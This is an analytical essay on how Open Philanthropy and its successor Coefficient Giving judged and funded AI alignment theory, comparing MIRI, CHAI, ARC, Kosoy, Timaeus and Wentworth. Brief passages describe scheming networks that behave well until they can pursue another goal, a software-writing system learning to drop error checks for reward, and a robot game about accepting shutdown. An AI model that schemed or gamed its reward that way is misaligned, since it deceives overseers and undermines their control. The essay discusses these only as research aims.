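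Researchers can test this theoretical work by experiment. They can pick an event that happens once in a million runs, run the model 100 million times, count roughly 100 cases, and compare that result with the estimate from the method that uses less computation. The guide recommended the area especially to people with strong theoretical backgrounds, and gave preference to projects that allowed this kind of test. None of the papers in the 2016 review gave a funder anything as easy to verify.

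The problem came from a paper by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, and the guide also recommended Hilton's explanation of ARC's research agenda. Open Philanthropy's favourite theoretical topic was closely connected with an organisation it had funded. The grantmakers could have read the paper and liked it, so this connection does not show that ARC influenced the list. The case still shows how a theorist can affect a funder's standards without advising anyone, by turning a vague aim into a problem with a measurable answer.

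The second area concerns inductive biases, the tendencies that lead training to produce one kind of network rather than another when both fit the data. For example, two networks could both score perfectly in training, though one follows its instructions and the other has a different goal and behaves well only until it has a chance to act on it, which researchers call scheming. The scores can't be used to tell them apart, so the likelihood of scheming depends on which kind of network training tends to produce. Open Philanthropy noted that people had debated this likelihood without a strong theoretical basis, and hoped that a theory of training could provide one.

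It also explained when it thought theory was worth funding. It considered thorough experiments on today's models more sensible than mathematics wherever they were possible. But some questions would require searching every possible input or output, which no experiment can do. As AI systems become more capable, the number of possibilities will grow and people may have reason to distrust what the systems say, so theory may become more necessary.

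To be eligible, researchers had to avoid relying heavily on assumptions that fail in realistic conditions, check that real neural networks did not commonly violate their claims, and work on something that could feasibly apply to language models. The guide also called for early experiments, preferably on small artificial models first and then on real ones.

These tests allowed idealised mathematics. The neural tangent kernel, a well-known theory, describes how a network would learn if its layers were infinitely wide. Open Philanthropy suggested studying how deep learning in real, finite networks differs from this limit. It also asked anyone who wanted to explain why networks perform so well on new data to address the "no free lunch" theorem, which is roughly that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every pattern the data could follow. An explanation must therefore include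 something about the real world that makes it easy for neural networks to learn.

### Theory that Open Philanthropy was unsure it could judge

Agent foundations would have fitted best in the third area. Under the heading of conceptual clarity, the guide listed questions about how to identify an agent, which superintelligent minds would remain stable when they reflected on themselves, and whether an AI system might represent its goals separately from its beliefs. It cited work by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of *Logical Induction*. Open Philanthropy required applicants to have a strong record of progress in "philosophically challenging domains" and preferred them to find some connection with experiments. For instance, they could test a definition of agency in a simulated world where simple agents emerge without being designed.

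Open Philanthropy said it set a high bar for theoretical alignment proposals because such topics had historically attracted thinkers more than their results justified, and because "we may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals".

The first reason is a judgement about the research that would count against it with any funder. The second is about Open Philanthropy's own staff, and a high bar is a poor remedy for it. Someone who cannot tell a good proposal from a bad one will reject more of both by being stricter, but will not choose better between them. They may also rely on reputation, which the requirement of a strong record encourages. Open Philanthropy commissioned outside reviewers to deal with the same difficulty in 2016, but did not promise to do so for conceptual work in either the call or the guide.

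Open Philanthropy gave almost the same warning about designing more transparent kinds of neural network, which is largely engineering, so the warning was not aimed only at philosophers. It also invited work that might expose mistakes in the guide itself. Applicants could propose to criticise existing research agendas, and the guide's examples of such criticism included writing by Soares, who had led MIRI during the 2016 review. Open Philanthropy was offering to pay for the kind of disagreement that was missing among its 2016 advisers, although a critic would have had to meet the high bar first.

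The fourth area, moonshots, was for entirely new ways to align systems far more intelligent than people. Proposals did not have to be theoretical, but they had to address a specific danger, such as scheming, and offer some chance of learning from real-world results. Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for three or six months of planning before a full project. It seems to have been less certain whether to mark this area as high-bar. The summary Open Philanthropy (2025) posted on a forum for alignment researchers has no high-bar warning beside moonshots, but the summary on its website does.

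The high bar is in tension with the call's argument that safety techniques for superintelligence would require fundamental research. Open Philanthropy also recognised that such research often takes years or decades to become useful. It thought theory could still be ready in time if AI took many years to become dangerously capable, or if society deliberately slowed AI down. If progress stayed fast, it thought AI assistants might speed up the theory as well. The 2016 advisers had doubted MIRI's work most in the case of fast progress. By 2025 Open Philanthropy expected fast progress and still thought some theory could matter, but it wanted theory about the networks that people were training.

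### From 300 words to a grant

Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy aimed to tell them within two weeks whether to submit a full proposal. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million. For a small grant, the full proposal and a short video call would usually be enough, while larger grants required more discussion of Open Philanthropy's main doubts. It hoped to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal. After the deadline of 15 April 2025, it kept the form open until 15 July for people it had asked to revise their ideas and apply again.

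This process suits a project that readers can quickly place in a known area. MIRI predicted in 2016 that reviewers would not appreciate its work without long conversations, and a researcher in the same position would have had three hundred words to earn such a conversation. However, an expression of interest took very little effort to write, and Open Philanthropy encouraged people to send one even if they were unsure that they would accept a grant.

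Open Philanthropy also asked forum readers what they thought of its priorities. Commenting on *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI*, one reader regretted that so few areas were directly about alignment, meaning building a system that does what its developer intends, and did not expect much from the moonshots. This reader had worked on MONA, a method that rewards an AI system for steps an overseer approves of rather than for the eventual outcome. Without it, a system that writes software might learn to leave out error checks because its programs then run faster. The resulting failures would appear much later, and the developers might blame them on bad luck.

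Another participant, Fabien, answered that AI companies would adopt such methods anyway if they improved products and ignore them otherwise. Fabien was more excited about the moonshots, for which Open Philanthropy had set a high bar. The first reader found this strange, because Fabien doubted that more practical research would be ready in time. Fabien later conceded being at least partly wrong about the practical work. Two well-informed people disagreed about whether ambitious new agendas were among the most or least promising items on the list, and Open Philanthropy had no measurement that could settle the question.

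The organisation does not appear to have published a list of winners for the 2025 call like the one for 2021. Granted AI, a website that collects funding notices, reproduces a university announcement from September 2025 that the computer scientist Huan Sun had won two grants under the call. This confirms that the call led to awards, but not that any went to theory. Some theory proposals may have been funded without an announcement, since the organisation now publicises only some of its grants.

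### Three grantmakers and their successors

By late 2025 the team had grown much less than its budget. In the job advertisement *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025), Coefficient Giving put its technical safety grants at $40 million in 2024 and expected more than $130 million in 2025. It had three grantmakers, about one for every $43 million. In 2016 Dewey had spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda before Open Philanthropy settled on a $500,000 grant. At that rate, a grantmaker would need more than four years of full-time work to cover one year's $43 million in grants. Larger grants take less time per dollar, but Coefficient Giving acknowledged that its staff had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals.

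The advertisement is also the clearest statement of where the standards now come from. Coefficient Giving wrote that its decisions on single grants, and in many cases on whole lines of research, would depend heavily on its grantmakers' "inside views", meaning their own assessments of the arguments rather than deference to experts or to a formula. Candidates had to judge whether a proposal was feasible, original and likely to contribute to its area, and to know the arguments for and against different lines of research. The most junior post called for six months to two years of relevant experience, and even junior staff regularly took on significant responsibility in areas they knew well.

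Several people joined in 2026. Matt MacDermott, who has a doctorate in computer science and previously worked at LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's AI safety nonprofit, started in January (Coefficient Giving, *Matt MacDermott*). Aidan Ewart, a former Anthropic research fellow, also started in January (Coefficient Giving, *Aidan Ewart*). Erin Robertson, who had studied mathematics and philosophy and helped to start an alignment research team, followed in May (Coefficient Giving, *Erin Robertson*). The profiles don't show whether theory was a reason for these appointments. A second economist, Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, is a program director alongside Favaloro. He moved to AI from research on priorities in global health and wellbeing (Coefficient Giving, *Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan*).

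Judgements about particular research therefore probably depend mostly on the program officers below the directors. Max Nadeau's Coefficient Giving profile describes earlier research on the interpretability of image and language models, and he has risen from program associate to program officer since joining in 2023. Mendel's position is less clear. His Coefficient Giving profile gives his title as senior program officer for "Short Timelines Special Projects" (a short timeline is a forecast that transformative AI will arrive soon), but a notice from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, lists him as a program officer on the technical team. Both men offer to mentor trainee grantmakers in interpretability, founding organisations and strategy, but neither lists theory.

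The same notice gives a rare description of how the team writes its criteria. A trainee may draft a section of a future call under a mentor's guidance, which usually involves a long literature review and consulting many people outside the organisation. A section can include eligibility criteria, so someone in their first months of grantmaking may draft a standard that established researchers have to meet.

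The method has an advantage over asking four advisers who know one another, but its results depend on whom the trainee asks. A trainee who consults 30 people who study trained networks will hear little in favour of a theory that does not start from such networks. Most people who know a small theoretical field well are also likely to be applicants. MATS does not say how trainees should choose whom to consult or whether they should discount the views of potential applicants.

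Coefficient Giving had hoped to update and reopen the 2025 call, perhaps permanently, but does not appear to have done so by late 2026. The closest thing to a new call is its *Project Tailwind*, which was online by September 2026. It invites people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives, rather than listing research questions with tests for each.

### What lasted when people left

Open Philanthropy kept assuming through every change of staff that alignment research should be about deep learning. Open Philanthropy and its advisers used this assumption for their early list of research topics, Beckstead and Bergal limited the 2021 call to work on deep learning, and the 2025 call required that results could apply to language models. Staff need not have passed the assumption on to their successors. Neural networks had become far more capable in the meantime, and a newcomer who had never heard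 of the earlier decisions could easily have reached the same view.

Dewey had also set a standard for theory in 2017, when he said he would think better of HRAD if someone used it to explain or repair a real AI system. In the 2025 guide, Open Philanthropy asked theorists to check their claims against real networks. The later test is easier to apply because researchers know what to do before they request funding. The two standards are closely similar, but nothing published shows that Nadeau, Mendel or Favaloro took the idea from Dewey.

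Views about good research probably passed from one team to the next more through personal contact than through documents. Bergal worked under Beckstead and then finished his call for proposals. Cotra helped write that call before taking over the programme, and she hired Nadeau, who was still there after she left. Steinhardt advised on MIRI in 2016 and helped set the terms of the 2021 call. Each new group included someone who had worked with the last one, which would explain how these views could persist even though Cotra described the programme in 2023 as something to rebuild.

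Much less of the careful 2016 procedure survived. Neither call provides for separate judgements of technical quality and relevance, and no comparable set of reviews has been published since 2016, though the staff may still commission some privately. A theorist who did badly in 2016 could at least read the objections and reply to them, as Soares did. In late 2026 a theorist has the criteria of a closed call to go by, and cannot tell from public sources whether the people who have joined since that call agree with those criteria.

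## Whether competing theories met the same standards

In August 2016, the month of its first grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy also recommended $5,555,550 over five years for a new research centre at UC Berkeley. It had sent MIRI's papers to four advisers and eight outside reviewers, but it published no review of the Berkeley centre's research. It later supported at least three other groups working on alignment theory and published even less about how it had judged them.

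### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, leads CHAI, the Berkeley centre. Its best-known theory treats value alignment as a game between a person and a machine. Both are scored on how well things go for the person, but only the person knows what counts as going well, so the machine has to learn this from what the person does.

Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw out a pile of old papers. It estimates an 80% chance that this would please its owner, a gain of 10 points, and a 20% chance that the papers matter, a loss of 20. If it acts at once, it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. If it checks first, and the owner stops it whenever the papers matter, it can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot therefore has a reason to let the owner stop it. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain of what the owner wants, and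 weakens if the owner often answers wrongly.

In *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, Open Philanthropy justified the grant mostly as a way to build the field. A centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and help establish the subject within machine learning. Open Philanthropy also thought Russell was more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic that it knew of, and its staff had talked with him several times. It did not name an investigator for the grant. The centre's possible topics included the properties of ideal value systems, which is as conceptual as anything in agent foundations.

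Open Philanthropy later renewed the grant for another five years, giving $11,955,246. It explained the renewal in two sentences and named Beckstead as the investigator. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019) records a further $200,000 for students and postdocs. More money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that hires people to work with the centre. Dewey investigated Open Philanthropy's grant of $705,000 to BERI, and Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships* describes another of $500,000. Including the original grant, these five grants total about $18.9 million, not counting other, earlier grants to BERI.

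### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy wrote *Optimal Predictors*, the unfinished draft that got very mixed reviews in 2016. Those reviews remain private.

Kosoy's agenda uses learning theory to prove how well an agent will do after a given amount of experience. The usual guarantees fail when a mistake can be permanent, because an agent that learns by trying everything may not survive to use what it learned. Kosoy wants a theory that covers such traps, as well as logical uncertainty and agents that learn about one another.

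Another part of the agenda is about how learners exploit structure. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts determine whether a bridge is safe. They can combine in 1,048,576 ways, and a learner that treats every combination as a separate case needs examples of them all. If each fact adds or removes a fixed amount of strength, there are only about 20 quantities to learn. Kosoy, in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, suggests that a theory of how learners exploit structure might explain why deep learning works so well on new data, or lead to competing methods with stronger guarantees.

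That document was an application for money to hire a third researcher, and it raised nothing. Kosoy's group, CORAL, had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The money came from MIRI, the British research agency ARIA, a donor lottery and two funds that support work on long-term risks, and none of it came from Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy had become a funder of CORAL by mid-2026. ALTER (2026), the Israeli organisation that pays Kosoy's salary, reported that CORAL had funding until about the end of 2027 from Open Philanthropy, ARIA and the UK's AI Security Institute. ALTER used "cG", for Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's later name, when describing its own funding but "Open Philanthropy" when describing Kosoy's, so her grant may predate the name change. There appears to be no public account of the grant's size, who judged it or why it was made. It is separate from a 2025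 grant that ALTER (2025) said was only for AI policy.

Open Philanthropy has therefore funded a researcher whose early theory divided its reviewers. Without a stated reason, outsiders cannot tell whether the standard changed, the work improved, or someone simply judged the work more favorably.

### Singular learning theory

Training a neural network means searching for settings that give low error. Singular learning theory uses algebraic geometry to study the shape of the region where the error is lowest. For example, a model might have two adjustable values, x and y, each limited to a fixed range. If the error is x² + y², the settings with an error below a small limit e form a disc of area πe, so dividing the limit by 100 divides the area by 100. If the error is x², those settings form a strip, and dividing the limit by 100 divides the area by only 10.

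The strip offers far more ways to be almost exactly right. As data accumulate, an ideal statistical learner favours solutions with more room around them over equally accurate ones with less. The theory measures this difference with the learning coefficient, which is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. Researchers hope that tracking it during training will show when a network acquires new internal structure and help them predict how the network will behave on unfamiliar data. However, the theory's main results are about the ideal learner, and engineers train real networks differently. In its 2025 guide, Open Philanthropy suggested studying how far deep learning departs from the theory's idealised limits.

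The main group applying the theory to safety is Timaeus, a nonprofit. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records two grants totalling $1,557,000 in January 2025, just before the call for proposals opened. The only reason it gives is that the work might show how training data and network design determine how models generalise, which could be useful for alignment. Timaeus said in an appeal to other donors, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, that it had established that its approach was viable, and cited new ways to estimate the learning coefficient as one result. Open Philanthropy may have checked this claim, but it named no reviewer.

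### Wentworth's natural abstractions

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world is full of useful summaries, such as the temperature and pressure of air, and that very different minds will arrive at the same ones. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules. Someone across the room can use its temperature and pressure but not the position of each molecule, because collisions quickly scramble those details. If the hypothesis is true, a network trained on enough data should contain something close to the human concept of a tree or a person, and developers might be able to find that concept and refer to it when they specify a goal. If it is false, a goal stated in human terms may match nothing in the network's representation of the world.

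Open Philanthropy appears never to have announced a grant for this agenda, and there is no evidence that Wentworth applied for one. He got support from the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker in the effective altruism community, whose *May 2021* (2021) describes a $35,000 grant for testing the hypothesis. Four of the six fund managers gave the grant the highest possible score, one gave a lower score and one did not vote. The fund cited Wentworth's output so far and its influence on leading safety researchers.

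When Wentworth applied again, an evaluator for the Fund questioned him in a public dialogue, *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*. The evaluator liked much of his past work but thought he had written little about his current direction, and wanted to understand it at least broadly before finishing the assessment. MIRI had said in 2016 that reviewers would need this sort of conversation.

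The Fund had ties to Open Philanthropy. Asya Bergal, who handled the 2021 call, was chairing the Fund when she, Zhang and colleagues reported on the $13 million of grants it had recommended between January 2022 and April 2023. Open Philanthropy also gave the Fund money, so it may have supported Wentworth and Kosoy indirectly.

### The six agendas compared

The table covers only Open Philanthropy's own grants and reviews. "Unknown" means no public record has turned up, so a review or a judge may still have existed.

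| Agenda | Judge | Outside review | Published reasoning | Stated link to deep learning | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI: agent foundations | Beckstead in 2016, the voting committee from 2019 | Eight reviewers in 2016, one in 2017 | Long in 2016, short later | Weak, according to the advisers | About $14.8 million |
| ARC: latent knowledge and heuristic arguments | Unknown | Unknown | Brief | Strategies meant to scale to future machine learning systems | About $1.5 million |
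| CHAI: value alignment as a game | Unknown in 2016, Beckstead for the renewal | Unknown | Moderate in 2016, mostly about field-building | Only that the centre would help make safety part of machine learning | At least $18.9 million |
| Kosoy: learning-theoretic agenda | Unknown | Two reviewers for the 2016 draft, unknown for the later grant | Unknown for the later grant | Unknown, though Kosoy proposes one | Unknown |
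| Timaeus: singular learning theory | Unknown | Unknown | One sentence | Explains how models generalise | About $1.6 million |
| Wentworth: natural abstractions | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No grant on record |

Most of the money in the table supported whole organisations, so the amounts do not measure what Open Philanthropy thought of each theory. CHAI's grants paid for students and experiments, and MIRI's paid for a second agenda on machine learning.

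### Five tests across the table

MIRI's weakest point was relevance to deep learning. ARC and Timaeus did well on it, at least according to the short descriptions of their grants. Natural abstractions would probably have done well too, since the hypothesis predicts what trained networks will learn. CHAI is harder to judge, because its game is about a machine that holds explicit probabilities about a person's goals and calculates what to do, and a trained network may not work that way. The advisers asked whether practical systems would ever face the obstacle in MIRI's HOL paper, and they could have asked whether such systems would ever play Russell's game. Dewey wrote in 2017 that work on specifying values, which CHAI was doing, had consistently seemed more promising to the advisers than HRAD, but they seem to have formed that opinion without a published review.

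Only MIRI's papers, including Kosoy's draft, had to pass a test of technical difficulty. The robot's choice about the papers takes two lines of arithmetic, and a reviewer asked how long a graduate student would need to work it out might have answered "an afternoon". The idea is still valuable, which supports Yudkowsky's view that good safety ideas can look easy. Singular learning theory draws on difficult modern geometry, but Open Philanthropy did not mention this as a reason to fund Timaeus. Difficulty seems to have mattered only when someone commissioned reviews that asked about it.

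Open Philanthropy relied on different kinds of expert support for different groups. It asked outsiders to read MIRI's work. With CHAI it relied on Russell's reputation, and his collaborators included professors at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. It also recorded a forecast of CHAI's success, giving a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one relevant technical adviser would think it had a reasonably good reputation. This forecast was about the centre's standing and could have come true without the centre proving anything. No expert opinion on ARC or Timaeus is public. Wentworth had enthusiastic support from the Fund's managers, who were close to the field but not Open Philanthropy's reviewers.

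CHAI had the best case on field-building because it could train doctoral students and give the subject a place in a leading department, which MIRI could not. Timaeus could have made a similar case. When it launched, it argued that the field was short of senior researchers and that its theory could be a natural bridge to established scientists. CORAL had only two researchers when it applied for money for a third, so it could not have trained many people, though its work might have attracted mathematicians.

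Neglect by other funders counted in favour of both MIRI and CHAI in 2016. MIRI had more than $2.4 million in reserve and expected $1.6 million to $2 million in revenue that year without Open Philanthropy's help, but Open Philanthropy thought traditional funders were unlikely to support it. Russell had about $2.1 million from three sources, most of it already committed, and had applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the result because it would take months and the competition was severe. Russell, as a Berkeley professor, could at least compete for that grant, so MIRI had the stronger claim to funding on neglect alone.

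The same test still matters. According to MATS, trainees at Coefficient Giving who look for new grants write up a possible project's importance, neglectedness and tractability, and interview outside experts. These criteria apply to every kind of research, but each grantmaker decides what makes a theory important.

### Why MIRI faced more questions

The evidence for bias is that the agenda furthest from the advisers' own approach received the most demanding published review. CHAI, which worked on problems the advisers liked, received 11 times as much funding as that agenda did in the same month, or more than twice as much per year, with no published check on its theory. Dai had made a similar complaint about Christiano's approach.

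Grant size explains only part of the difference. A funder can reasonably spend less time on a $265,000 grant to ARC than on MIRI, for which Open Philanthropy was considering up to $3 million over two years. But grant size doesn't explain the most important part, the difference between MIRI and CHAI, because CHAI's grant was even larger.

MIRI's distance from academia better explains why Open Philanthropy treated it differently from CHAI. Russell and his colleagues at CHAI had spent years meeting the standards of universities and journals, so Open Philanthropy would have learned little by paying more professors to read their papers. It had no such evidence about most of MIRI's work. It also said that it wrote about MIRI at such length partly because other donors found the institute hard to assess and would want a frank opinion. The shorter account of CHAI therefore does not necessarily mean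 that anybody thought less carefully about it.

This defence works for technical quality but not for relevance. Journals and hiring committees had checked whether Russell's group did good computer science, but not whether a theory of a machine uncertain about its owner's wishes would make advanced AI safer. The question of whether research would make advanced AI safer was marked as most important on the advisers' 2016 form for MIRI, and a fair process would have asked it of both groups.

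Personal closeness does not explain the pattern well either. In *Criticism Thread*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one participant complained that technical alignment money went to San Francisco Bay Area groups with strong ties to Open Philanthropy's staff. Another pointed out that ARC, whose founder had about the closest ties of anyone, had received only $265,000 in the two years under discussion. MIRI was also in Berkeley, and its director had lived with two analysts at Open Philanthropy's parent organisation. CORAL, which employs Kosoy, is in Israel, so its funding is another exception.

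More scrutiny also brought MIRI some benefits. The anonymous review of logical induction helped raise its funding in 2017, and over five years MIRI received far more than ARC or Timaeus. This would be hard to explain if the advisers' preferences had controlled everything.

UK AISI, which also supports CORAL, has tried to reduce such differences by using a single procedure. It received more than 800 applications for the first round of its Alignment Project and assessed every one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the ability of the team. It then shortlisted 101, helped those applicants strengthen their case, and announced 60 grantees. This gives an unfamiliar theorist some of the conversation that MIRI wanted, though only after assessors have judged the written application. A single procedure cannot remove an assumption that all the assessors share. If they all expect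 theory to be about neural networks, they will score a theory of ideal reasoners badly on relevance every time.

### A reasonable bet, and what it excludes

The most charitable account of Open Philanthropy's choices is that it expected deep learning to produce advanced AI, so it preferred theories that could apply to neural networks and mostly kept to that preference. This account fits ARC and Timaeus, and it could fit Kosoy's grant if her work on how learners generalise attracted the funder.

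The bet was compatible with support for theory. Open Philanthropy introduced the theoretical topics in *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI* by writing that people trust nuclear power plants and orbital rockets because of well-tested theories, and that AI needed something similar. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) compares AI with steam engines, which industry built first and then needed a science of how they worked to prevent disasters. Jesse Hoogland co-founded Timaeus, so the grantee and the funder were making much the same case.

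The steam engine is a good analogy for this kind of theory because the machine came before the theory. MIRI's own example is Shannon's account of ideal chess, which came before any strong chess program. A funder who has steam engines in mind will ask what a theory explains about existing networks, a question that someone thinking of chess will consider premature. Open Philanthropy partly recognised this problem in the 2025 guide. It complained that research on agency had been divorced from real AI systems, but accepted that this was partly because the research was about powerful systems that did not yet exist.

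Open Philanthropy's reading list also included work from both traditions. It listed explanations of ARC's agenda and Kosoy's together as examples of how to argue for a research programme, and cited Wentworth alongside Soares as a critic of other people's programmes. So Open Philanthropy knew about these theories and recommended arguments about them, while setting a high standard for anyone who asked it to fund more such work.

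Some critics argue that the bet undermines itself because Open Philanthropy is counting on AI assistants to help solve alignment, but nobody can safely give an assistant this task without first understanding what to ask for, and that understanding has to come from theory. They also say that promising theorists take experimental jobs they don't believe in because those are the jobs that exist. Favaloro instead attributed the low level of technical grants overall to a shortage of grantmakers. He also wrote that when the team looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

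Both accounts can be true, because a funder's standards affect what people propose. If theorists believe only work on neural networks will get funded, they will propose it or leave, and the funder will find few good proposals of any other kind. Favaloro's observation is therefore weak evidence that good theorists are scarce. But the critics have not shown that many strong projects went unfunded, and Open Philanthropy does not publish the proposals it declines.

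### Whether deep learning's success vindicates the test

Ten years after the advisers reviewed MIRI's work, the most capable AI systems are large neural networks, and they have improved much faster than most people expected. Anyone who bet on a different kind of system has been wrong so far. This supports preferring theories that apply to neural networks. It also makes it less likely that advanced AI will look quite unlike the systems of 2017, a possibility that was Dewey's largest source of hope for HRAD.

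The advisers also had to assume that a theory of ideal reasoning would be of little use for neural networks. The networks' success at practical tasks does not prove this. It might even increase the need for such a theory, if networks become capable agents whose reasoning people cannot follow and the experimental methods stop working. MIRI's change of direction does not settle the matter either. Its stated reason for putting policy and communications first was slow progress, which does not imply that its research had been about the wrong kind of machine.

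Whether Open Philanthropy treated the groups fairly is a separate question, because it depends on what it asked of each at the time. Suppose an employer gives one applicant a driving test and hires another on a good reference. If the first applicant fails, the employer was right not to hire them as a driver, but still does not know whether the second can drive. Similarly, deep learning's success counts against some of MIRI's assumptions, but it does not show that the game between a person and a machine describes any system people will build.

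Open Philanthropy could easily have made a direct comparison in 2016 by having two advisers assess a paper from Russell's group, CHAI, on the same form it used for MIRI's papers. The advisers may have discussed such a paper in private, but no completed form for CHAI has ever been published alongside those for MIRI.
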